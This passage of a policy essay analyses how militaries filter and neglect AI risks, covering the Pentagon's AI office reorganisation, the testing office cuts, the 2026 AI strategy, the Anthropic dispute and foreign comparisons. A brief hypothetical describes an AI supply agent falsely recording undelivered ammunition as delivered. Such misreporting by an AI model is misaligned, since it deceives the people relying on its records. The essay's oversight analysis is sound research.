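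Both sides worried that professional interests could bias the survey. Macdonald and Schneider left pilots out because the future of pilots' jobs depended on which aircraft the military bought. Anderson and colleagues replied that about half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed planes. The critics who flew drones also had a stake in the answer. The survey is now more than a decade old and asked about drones flown by people, so it provides little evidence about trust in AI today.

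The survey still allows a comparison between users' views and a service's decision. *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) reports that respondents wrote in a preferred aircraft more than 100 times without being asked. The A-10 received 48 percent of these mentions, the F-16 9 percent and the F-15 1 percent. The Air Force was then trying to retire the A-10, arguing that it could not afford both to keep a single-mission plane and to prepare for an advanced enemy. The Air Force may have undervalued support for ground troops, or it may have judged correctly that other missions mattered more. The controllers saw mainly one mission, and those who volunteered a favorite presumably felt strongly about it.

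### Biased people and filtering organizations

The A-10 figures show what controllers thought, but not what happened to their opinions inside the Air Force. Individuals may hold biased views about a risk, or they may judge it well while their organization passes only some of their judgments on to the people who set budgets.

Surveys are a good way to test for individual bias because researchers can randomly give similar people different information and compare their answers, as Kahn and colleagues did. Filtering is harder to study because it happens between people, such as when a superior shortens a memo or a planner cuts a budget line. Anonymity makes officers' answers more honest by removing the superior whose reaction might keep them quiet, but it also removes much of what a researcher studying filtering would need to observe.

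Small differences in how often officials forward warnings can have large effects when a warning must pass through several of them. If there are five officials and each forwards 90 percent of the warnings received, about 59 percent reach the top (0.9⁵). If each forwards 80 percent, about 33 percent do. A survey of 100 officials could easily miss this ten-point difference, even though it would stop nearly half of the warnings that would otherwise get through.

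Promotions can have a similar effect without changing anyone's mind. If a service promotes officers who favor its main programs, its leadership will come to favor them too, even if the officers who joined held many different views.

In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko remarked that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because top leaders describe AI as a way to keep an advantage over adversaries. If so, officers' doubts may never appear in their official recommendations. But an officer can also reasonably support a technology they distrust if going without it seems worse.

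Experiments with cadets tell us little about the officials who set budgets. The average West Point participant was 22 and had no program to defend. Cadets who become generals will first spend decades in the Army and pass several promotion boards, and many of the officials who review budgets are civilians who never attended a military academy. The task was also very different. Identifying an airplane takes seconds, while people with competing claims argue over a budget request for months. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with mid-career and senior officers and with other branches of the military. That would show whether over-trust varies with experience or service, but it would still measure individual judgment.

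### An experiment on the filter

A researcher could test for filtering more directly by giving officers the same memo about an AI risk and varying which service gains or loses money. The memo might describe an AI supply agent that sometimes records undelivered ammunition as delivered. Every copy would present the same evidence, likely harm and $40 million remedy. In one version, the reader's own service would receive new money for the remedy, and in another it would have to cut existing programs to pay for it. In two more versions, a different service would receive the money or make the cuts.

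Each officer would estimate the chance of serious harm, decide whether to send the memo to a superior, and rank it against other requests for money. The versions about another service are needed because officers may prefer new money to cuts no matter which service is affected. Suppose 70 percent of officers forward the memo when their own service gains money and 50 percent when it loses money, compared with 62 and 57 percent when the memo is about another service. The effect of self-interest would be (70 − 50) − (62 − 57), or 15 percentage points.

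If officers gave the same estimates of harm but forwarded the memo less often when their service would lose money, they would be holding back information about a risk they recognized. If their estimates also fell, their interests would be affecting their judgment of the danger. If neither changed, budget interests would look less important, at least for this risk.

The researcher could also give some officers a memo about an enemy breaking into the same system, with the same stated probability and damage. If officers forwarded that memo more often than the other one, regardless of who paid, Lynn Eden's organizational frames would explain their choices better than money would.

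The experiment would need far more people than Lushenko's did. Reliably detecting a 15-point effect would take about 1,400 officers if each read one memo. Fewer would be needed if each read several, but they might then guess the purpose and give answers that make them look good. Recruiting people who prepare real budgets, including civilians, would also be important, because cadets have little experience of losing money to another service.

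Even this version would test only one step in the filter. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments for studying how an organization's procedures affect the use of AI, and a similar experiment could test more of the steps. One officer would summarize the memo for a second, who would summarize it for a third, and so on until the last person divided a fixed budget. Researchers could then see where the warning weakened or disappeared, and whether this happened more often when the officers' own service would have to pay.

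## Audits, staffing and budgets in the Pentagon's adoption of AI

Researchers can rarely experiment on the officials who set budgets, but auditors can track what those officials fund. Since 2018 the Pentagon has created a central AI office, moved it up and then down the hierarchy, and left most of its responsible-AI posts empty. It has also cut the number of its independent weapons testers by well over half. Political appointees signed most of the orders and often gave reasons, which makes it easier to tell their choices apart from a military service's efforts to protect its own interests.

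### The Pentagon's main AI office

In June 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center was to coordinate AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. It also worked on problems the services shared, such as predicting equipment failures, disaster relief, office work and troops' health. None of these was a service's core mission, so the center could take them up with little opposition. They were also sensible areas for testing an immature technology.

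In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the center to merge with three other data and software organizations (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). The merger created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the office report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering, a change the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion".

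Feinberg argued in his memo that the move would put AI strategy, development and use under one official, bring researchers closer to the people who deploy their work, and settle who pays for shared AI platforms in the long run. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, defended the move the following May, describing "a great opportunity for us to move much more quickly" (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026).

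Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, thought the move signaled to the troops that AI "isn't a priority". Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argued that putting AI under a research office would make it look like an experiment and subject it to the slow ordinary budget process. They cited a command-and-control program that CDAO led while reporting to the deputy secretary. It produced a first usable version in 18 months and was in use worldwide six months later. Radha Plumb used to run CDAO, so she had a reason to defend its standing, just as Mapes had a reason to praise his new bosses.

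The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, offers better evidence. It once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". Congress then required its director to report directly to the secretary. This supports the critics, although one office's experience may not apply to another.

Both sides mainly argued about which arrangement would get AI into use faster. But the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff were also part of CDAO and moved down a level with it. DefenseScoop reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical employees from the office. It also reported that, according to budget documents, the office of CDAO's chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources".

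Political appointees' decisions explain the move better than the services' interests do. No public evidence shows that the services asked for a weaker central office, though one might suit them. The research under secretary gained an office, so the secretary's own staff may also have bargained over the change. Drafts of Feinberg's memo might show who proposed it, if they become public.

### The responsible-AI office

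GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, traces the Pentagon's responsible-AI program to ethical principles adopted in 2020. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks and left the services and agencies to carry them out. The plan presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. The West Point cadets responded more to well-tested advisers, which gives that theory some support.

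A 2023 memo authorized ten responsible-AI posts at CDAO, including one for an ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report. By February 2026 the office had filled three. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while CDAO was restructuring after its move. By then, officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department, or 126 for each filled post. This ratio overstates the problem, since the services and agencies have their own responsible-AI leads and the central staff does not have to review every use.

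The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the council still has no charter and 29 of the 64 tasks remained unfinished in April 2026. GAO linked the gap in meetings to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. Officials may therefore have neglected the council partly in favor of other safety work.

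The council's lapse also began before Hegseth and his appointees took office in January 2025, so they did not start it. It is harder to tell how long the posts have been empty. If CDAO filled most of them in 2024 and lost the staff in 2025, the new administration's job cuts are the likely cause, but if it never filled them, the neglect began earlier.

Officials from four services and agencies told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. These accounts are evidence against the idea that the services try to escape central oversight. But a council that only shares advice doesn't restrict them, and they might resist one that could stop their programs.

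GAO also surveyed ten services and agencies in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Four had not identified any operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. GAO warned against generalizing from ten cases. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent. But an official who wants to fix a risk usually needs to cite a requirement, and at least four programs had none that matched the tenets.

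The Pentagon's response to an older set of recommendations shows which kinds of advice it follows. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made seven, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. It has since carried out six, which mostly called for strategies, roadmaps, performance measures and a shared vocabulary. It has not finished the seventh, which called for guidance on the roles and responsibilities of the services and other organizations that work together on AI. Officials once expected to publish the main document soon after October 2024, and now expect to finish in April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation. GAO also still lists as open a separate recommendation that the Pentagon fully define and identify its AI workforce.

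Theories of bureaucratic politics would predict this pattern, because offices have less reason to resist a glossary than a document that assigns responsibilities, which benefits some of them at the expense of others. Reorganization is a competing explanation, since Feinberg's move required the Pentagon to rewrite CDAO's charter, and it is hard to assign roles while the central office's own role is changing. But the guidance was already late before the move.

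### Why Congress created an independent test office

The responsible-AI staff can advise a program, but the services run its operational tests. An independent office under the secretary of defense has overseen those tests since 1983. Its director approves the test plans for major weapons and reports the results to the secretary and Congress.

Congress created the office because the people who tested weapons had an interest in the results. In GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), auditors told a Senate committee that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities". At the same hearing, Senator William Roth argued that officers and civilians, like contractors, wanted to hurry a weapon into production because "their reputations are at stake". In the same opening statement, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why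 weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he acknowledged that moving quickly had many benefits, as long as somebody independent checked the weapon.

According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office after scandals over the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Pentagon leaders objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*

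They and others kept trying to weaken the office. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the office caused unnecessary oversight and interfered with the services' discretion, and the next year the department proposed reducing the office's authority. In December 1995, Senator David Pryor complained in the Congressional Record (1995) that a conference committee was considering abolishing it. These attempts, made under a Democratic president, show that hostility to the testers predates Hegseth.

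GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined the test office's effect on 13 weapons. In at least eight cases, the office had obtained or supported more testing than the service had planned. The Army, for instance, had made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin anti-tank missile since its first operational tests, but did not intend to test it again until more than a year after full production began. The test office insisted on an earlier trial in which soldiers carried the missiles a realistic distance before firing. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned.

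In another case, the Air Force saw no need to test a mass parachute drop from C-17 transports before deciding on full production. The test office forced it to hold one. During the drop, turbulence behind planes flying in close formation made parachutes swing or collapse, which could have killed paratroopers.

GAO found that service officials typically wanted less testing and would accept more risk, which is some of the strongest evidence that service interests affect which dangers are tested for. The services had a reasonable counterargument that the extra tests were unnecessary or beyond their resources. GAO was also not neutral by 1997. It had publicly opposed the 1994 proposal, and the two senators who requested its study, Roth and Charles Grassley, had helped write the 1983 law. However, the Javelin's wiring was faulty regardless of what anyone thought of the office.

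GAO noted that the test office had no authority to keep an unproven weapon system out of production. The office could only make sure that the secretary and Congress knew what the tests had found.

### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth wrote that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He also ended all contractor support within a week, though the office could request contractors again after 60 days, subject to the deputy secretary's review.

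The Pentagon therefore presented the cuts as an efficiency measure and argued that the office would still do everything the law required. This position is coherent, because an office that has grown for forty years may well do some unnecessary work, and Congress can write a duty into law if it wants to protect it.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126 before the memo to 30 after it, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database.

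The reorganization also damaged the office by replacing its deputy directors, whose standing was roughly that of a two-star general, according to Military Times, with less senior staff. Rank matters because testers have to tell generals and admirals things they would rather not hear. The panel that reviewed nuclear weapons safety in 1990 worried about a similar mismatch in rank.

GAO's evidence about the effects of the cuts comes largely from staff who had lost colleagues and may have feared for their own jobs, so they had good reasons to stress the dangers. Neither they nor GAO identified a fielded weapon with a flaw that the office had missed as a result, but such flaws take time to appear, and fewer people are now looking for them.

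The recovery from 30 posts to 45 was uneven.

| Part of the test office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May column adds up to 89, not 126, perhaps because it omits two directorates that the reorganization abolished. One of them handled emerging technologies, which presumably included AI. By January, cyber assessment had regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare had about a quarter of its original number. One would expect this if cyberattacks have established sponsors that newer dangers lack. The numbers are small, though, and the office may have judged cyberattacks more urgent.

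### Programs per post

The number of programs per post is a rough measure of the testers' workload, but it depends heavily on who is counted.

| What is counted | Programs per post before | Programs per post after |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts, June 2025 | 265 ÷ 126 = 2.1 | 173 ÷ 30 = 5.8 |
| Authorized civilian posts, January 2026 | 265 ÷ 126 = 2.1 | 173 ÷ 45 = 3.8 |
| Civilian and military staff | 265 ÷ 94 = 2.8 | 173 ÷ 60 = 2.9 |
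| January 2026 posts, had no programs left the list | 265 ÷ 126 = 2.1 | 265 ÷ 45 = 5.9 |

The workload nearly tripled by the first measure but hardly changed by the third. The third measure uses a defense official's count of 82 civilians and 12 military members before the cuts, from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and assumes that the later 45 civilian and 15 military posts were all filled. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher pre-cut count of 106 civilians, so the starting point is uncertain. The totals include administrative staff, the dates of the two counts do not match exactly, and a new bomber takes far more work than a radio.

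These ratios exclude contractors, who may have been the largest loss. Even if each of the 96 eliminated posts cost $250,000 a year, a generous estimate, removing them would save only $24 million. That is less than a tenth of the $300 million that Hegseth promised, so most of the savings probably had to come from contracts for analysis and support.

The ratios can also improve when coverage gets worse, since the office has less to oversee each time a program leaves the list. Some programs left because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended. But the office also dropped some because it decided they no longer needed oversight, and nobody outside the office knows how many of those it would still have dropped with a full staff.

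In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The law doesn't explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programs. A program built around new AI software may well be one of them, because the services choose the fast track when they want something quickly.

Hegseth signed the order for the cuts, and the Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, took part in the internal review. Political appointees are therefore the best explanation for the timing. The services had wanted less outside testing for decades, so they probably did not mind the cuts, but this does not prove that they influenced the decision. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats,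 asked Hegseth whether the services or the defense industry had helped choose which programs left the list. The answer would be some of the most useful evidence about service interests in this dispute.

Strategic judgment is a weaker explanation for the cuts, because there should then be some record of officials comparing the danger of slower weapons with the danger of untested ones. Hegseth defended such a trade-off in November 2025, but only six months after the cuts. Congress also required a report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office missed the deadline and still had not submitted the report by May 2026.

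Outsiders will now find it harder to judge the results. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed its public annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Such reports are one of the few ways outsiders can learn that a program is failing its tests.

### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a six-page AI strategy under Hegseth's name. It describes military AI as a race and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", but it does not define alignment or estimate either risk.

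The memo's instructions put this ranking into practice. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and officials must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing suppliers. Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy AI. Officials must also eliminate "blockers" where they inhibit rapid fielding, and the memo's list of these includes testing and certification as well as obstacles to contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

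The board's authority makes it much more important whether a testing requirement is set by law or by policy. The board cannot waive the statute that governs operational testing of major weapons, but it could presumably waive parts of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that includes requirements for testing autonomous systems. A service can now complain to the board every month about a safety review it finds inconvenient, but an engineer who wants an additional review has no equivalent board.

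Speed can be the right choice. Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of a serious failure from 5 percent to 2 percent. The extra month is justified only if a failure would do more than about 33 times as much harm as the delay (1 ÷ 0.03). Hardly any failure of software that drafts routine letters would be that bad, but a failure of an AI agent that helps select targets easily could be. The strategy covers both kinds of system, since its first projects include a chatbot service for three million personnel and a network of agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A single ranking of the risks is unlikely to suit both equally well.

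The memo also complicates the argument from competition by stating that the United States leads in military AI and must build on that lead. A country that is ahead can usually do more testing than one that is behind, unless its lead is small or shrinking. Plumb and Horowitz want faster adoption and worry about China, but they reject the choice between speed and responsible use as a false one.

The memo also changed what responsible AI means. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. It orders CDAO to align all existing AI policy accordingly. Staff who joined the responsible-AI office to check systems' reliability might end up reviewing whether suppliers' terms are too strict.

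Civilian direction explains this strategy memo better than service interests do. The memo puts pressure on the services. It requires each service to name an official to integrate AI, and it puts at risk the funding of exercises that don't use AI in a meaningful way. Barry Posen's theory predicts such intervention when civilians fear a foreign rival. The theory would also suggest the memo's ranking of the risks, since a leader worried about a rival will tend to fear delay more than flaws in American systems.

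### Spending on AI and on testing

The $58.5 billion AI request for fiscal 2027 has no separate figure for safety, but the test office's budget offers a rough comparison. Warren and Norcross say that budget was cut by almost 80 percent. If that cut is the same as Hegseth's $300 million in savings, the office's annual budget fell from about $375 million to about $75 million, and the AI request is nearly 800 times the reduced budget.

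This comparison overstates the imbalance. The services pay for most of their own tests, developers spend money on reliability, and some of the $58.5 billion will pay for both. The figures also come from different years, and the test office oversees every kind of weapon. Still, restoring independent oversight would cost relatively little, since the entire $300 million is about half of one percent of the AI request.

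Money cannot be the reason the responsible-AI office left seven posts empty. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, filling them would take $1.75 million, or 0.003 percent of the request. Specialists may be hard to recruit on government pay, but the January strategy orders the whole department to use special hiring and pay authorities for AI talent. The posts more likely stayed empty because the office was in the middle of a reorganization and nobody senior enough made them a priority.

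Congress has tried to protect the test office's funding by requiring the secretary, in the defense law for fiscal 2026, to request enough for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Officials can still dispute how much is enough and whether those duties include fast-track programs. A separate budget line for testing and assuring AI would make neglect easier to see, but it would also make the funding easier to cut. A service might prefer to keep the funding inside each program, where engineers can adjust spending as they learn.

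### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon acted much more forcefully on the risk of depending on a supplier. The January strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

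The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a danger to national security. Commanders do need to know that a tool will keep working in any lawful operation, and there is a democratic argument for letting elected leaders and the law, rather than a company, decide what the military may do. Anthropic went to court to challenge being designated a risk. There is also a safety argument for its position, since a developer may know better than a buyer where its model is likely to fail. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it could have declined Anthropic's terms without declaring the company a risk.

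The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, and the majority accepted the argument about the company's influence over its models. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Bot Mutiny also reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

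Service interests explain this episode poorly. US forces reportedly used Claude in Iran even after the designation, so the people running operations apparently found it useful and had something to lose from the designation. The conflict was between political appointees and a company over who sets the limits on military AI. The California ruling suggests that a wish to punish the company may have been part of the motive, while the appeals ruling partly supports the strategic explanation.

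The strategic explanation would be more convincing if the Pentagon treated other forms of supplier influence the same way. Its strategy calls for new models within 30 days of release, so every supplier will frequently change the software that troops rely on. The Air Force told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This also forces the military to rely on what companies tell it, and makes hidden flaws harder to find. But a lack of transparency doesn't stop a commander from using a model, as a supplier's restrictions can.

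## Comparisons with other countries' militaries

The American services have their own budgets and allies in Congress, who can rescue a program that a defense secretary wants to end. China's leader, by contrast, can dissolve a whole branch of the armed forces. The head of Britain's armed forces has commanded the service chiefs since 2025, and Israel's forces share one general staff. Ukrainian soldiers can get drones from donors when their generals won't order any. If service interests largely determine which AI risks receive attention, these countries are likely to neglect somewhat different risks.

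### China's party army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy and air force, belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state. Xi Jinping chairs the party's Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The ground forces traditionally dominated the PLA. In 1958 the air force had 12.2 percent of its personnel and the navy 5.8 percent, according to *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel 2018). Until Xi's reforms of 2015 and 2016, the departments that ran the whole military also served as the army's headquarters.

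Xi gave the army a separate headquarters and created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. He broke that force up in April 2024. One of its successors, the Information Support Force, runs the military's networks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the Information Support Force got its own university, which trains technical officers in subjects such as big data. The United States needed an act of Congress to create the Space Force, so Xi can make somebody responsible for a new danger much more easily than an American defense secretary can. The Information Support Force has an obvious interest in network failures and intrusions. No public source establishes whether any Chinese office is responsible for misalignment.

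Fravel argues that party politics also determines when the PLA can change how it plans to fight. China has adopted nine national military strategies since 1949, but only those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 required major changes in forces and training. Each followed a foreign war that had shown a new way of fighting and came when party leaders agreed on basic policies and on who was in charge. Divided leaders draw senior officers into politics, while united leaders can leave military affairs to them, since the officers belong to the party themselves and are unlikely to choose a strategy it would reject.

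The delays are the most persuasive part of this argument. China faced a clear Soviet threat from 1969, and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War changed how many militaries thought about fighting, but the Cultural Revolution and its aftermath held up a new strategy until 1980. After the Gulf War of 1991, when the party was recovering from the split over the Tiananmen protests, a new strategy took only two years. Barry Posen expected civilians to force change on reluctant officers, but in these cases the officers led it. The theory did not predict the 1964 strategy, which came from Mao Zedong's intervention. Fravel also concedes that party unity is hard to measure, and a researcher who already knows when the strategy changed may be inclined to see unity in those years.

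Fravel's argument is about military strategy, but it implies that Chinese officers will have less freedom to act on AI risks when the party leadership is divided. It also suggests that they will have little say over AI in nuclear forces, because the party has never delegated nuclear strategy to them.

### AI risks in Chinese military writing

Researchers have sampled what Chinese officers and defense experts publish about AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 journal articles and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read a year of articles on military theory in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. Wang and colleagues reviewed PLA-related journals and news reports.

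| Study | Writings | Period | Risks that writers discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles | 2020 to 2022 | Untrustworthy systems, escalation, civilian deaths, friendly fire, weak testing |
| Takagi | About 370 newspaper articles, 132 of which mention military AI | 2023 | Loss of control, biased data, unintended first strikes, escalation |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles and news pieces | January 2024 to July 2025 | Scarce data, poorly trained users, hacking, enemy deception, AI that invents facts |

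Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or AI acting outside human control, though Takagi had found many writers discussing both dangers a year or two earlier. Chinese officers may have lost interest, but the samples also differ. Takagi's articles were essays on future war, where speculation is common. Many of the articles in Wang's sample came from technical journals, whose authors are usually trying to improve an algorithm, and some were available only as abstracts. Takagi counted how many articles discussed each main use of AI but not how many discussed each danger. One team would have to apply the same search to the same publications over several years to find out whether interest fell.

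Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the silence. The writers may not appreciate these dangers, they may discuss them only in classified journals, or the PLA may see them as a job for civilian safety researchers. The third reason would fit the prediction that militaries neglect risks that none of their offices is responsible for.

Chinese military writing that did discuss escalation sometimes attributed the danger to the United States. Shi Haiming, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, and two colleagues warned that a "hegemonic country" with many autonomous weapons would intervene abroad more readily. This fits the prediction that militaries emphasize the risks of a rival's AI, but it is also one of the safer arguments for a Chinese officer to publish.

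State-owned companies build most of China's weapons, and they have their own interests. Defense-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16 of the 59 articles Bresnick reviewed, and people at the PLA or its academies wrote 20. Because open criticism can damage a career in China, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacked it. That is sensible, but an engineer who recommends better sensors may also want to sell them. Doubts about whether a system can be trusted are less useful for selling it, so they are probably more sincere.

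### Commanders' authority and false reports

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number of articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI and command roughly tripled over the same period, so the message became only slightly more common among them.

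Chinese officers write about one form of losing control, in which a machine takes over the commander's decisions. Lim points out that defending commanders' authority also protects the standing of professional officers. But the officers' argument that only a person can bear responsibility for war is also reasonable.

They have been quieter about a danger that Xi helped create. By January 2026, investigations and dismissals had reduced the Central Military Commission from seven members to two, Xi and a career disciplinary official. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to report that their units are ready for war, whether or not they are, and AI systems that advise commanders may learn from those reports. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to this danger.

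About 340 of the articles connect AI with data quality or management, and others discuss falsified data. But Lim found none that linked political pressure on officers to corrupted data for military AI. The leadership knows that units exaggerate, since new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim's keyword searches can't show whether officers have missed the connection or see it but consider it unwise to publish.

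Xi can overrule any Chinese military service, but nobody in the military can safely tell him that his own campaign is causing a risk. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that party leaders might use AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers, and that such systems would probably make escalation more likely. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's published purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024. These requests are closer to actual spending than newspaper articles are, so comparing the number for testing tools with the number for targeting tools would be a better measure of the PLA's attention to risk.

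### Parliament and the services in Britain

British services answer to an elected defense secretary. The 2025 reforms put the chief of the defence staff in command of the service chiefs and centralized control of much equipment spending. A 2024 directive on dependable AI requires each defense organization to have a senior officer responsible for the subject. The ministry's outside ethics panel can advise on projects but can't veto them.

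Two British parliamentary committees emphasized nearly opposite dangers in military AI. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons, in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), concentrated on human control and wanted Britain to seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command. The House of Commons Defence Committee, in *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025), worried more that the Ministry of Defence was adopting AI too slowly and treating it as a novelty. Neither committee had a service budget to protect. Much of the contrast probably comes from their subjects, since the Lords were asked about weapons and the Commons about capacity. People outside the services can therefore also focus on the risks they see in their own work.

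Neither committee can stop a program, but ministers have to answer them in public. This draws attention to escalation and human control that the services might not give them, but it doesn't guarantee staff or money for work on either issue. A skills shortage, rather than organizational interests, could also explain why some risks are neglected. The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the ministry had too few people with digital skills, which would hold back testing as well as adoption.

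### Targeting software in Israel

Israel's chief of the general staff commands the ground forces, navy, air force and military intelligence, under the elected government. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, described a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that the army approved its wide use after staff checked several hundred names and found it about 90 percent accurate. The program reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. If the same error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 would have been marked by mistake.

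The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on low-ranking targets to save time. If they were right, the army measured how often the software misidentified people but stopped measuring some of the harm that followed.

The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It said its systems only help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not seen the sample behind the 90 percent figure, so they can't settle the dispute.

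In Abraham's account, a unified command did not lead to more attention to civilian harm. One approval was enough to spread the software, and no rival service had a reason to challenge it. Commanders wanted many targets quickly after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, which fits the prediction that officers discount risks when fixing them would reduce performance. But political and military leaders may also have knowingly accepted more civilian deaths, in which case service interests would explain little.

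### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian soldiers were already using small civilian quadcopters such as the Chinese-made Mavic. According to Kurs' *Reznikov*, former defense minister Oleksii Reznikov asked the commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, why the General Staff had not formally requested the quadcopters. Zaluzhnyi replied that the military called them "wedding drones". The General Staff was mostly ordering specialized military aircraft, such as the Turkish Bayraktar.

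Reznikov has a reason to blame someone else for the delay, and he also said that the United States opposed buying drones from China. Steckler cites the defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, who describes a broader pattern of top leaders resisting drones that seemed low-tech. They resisted early first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed, and later fiber-optic ones. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame these doubts.

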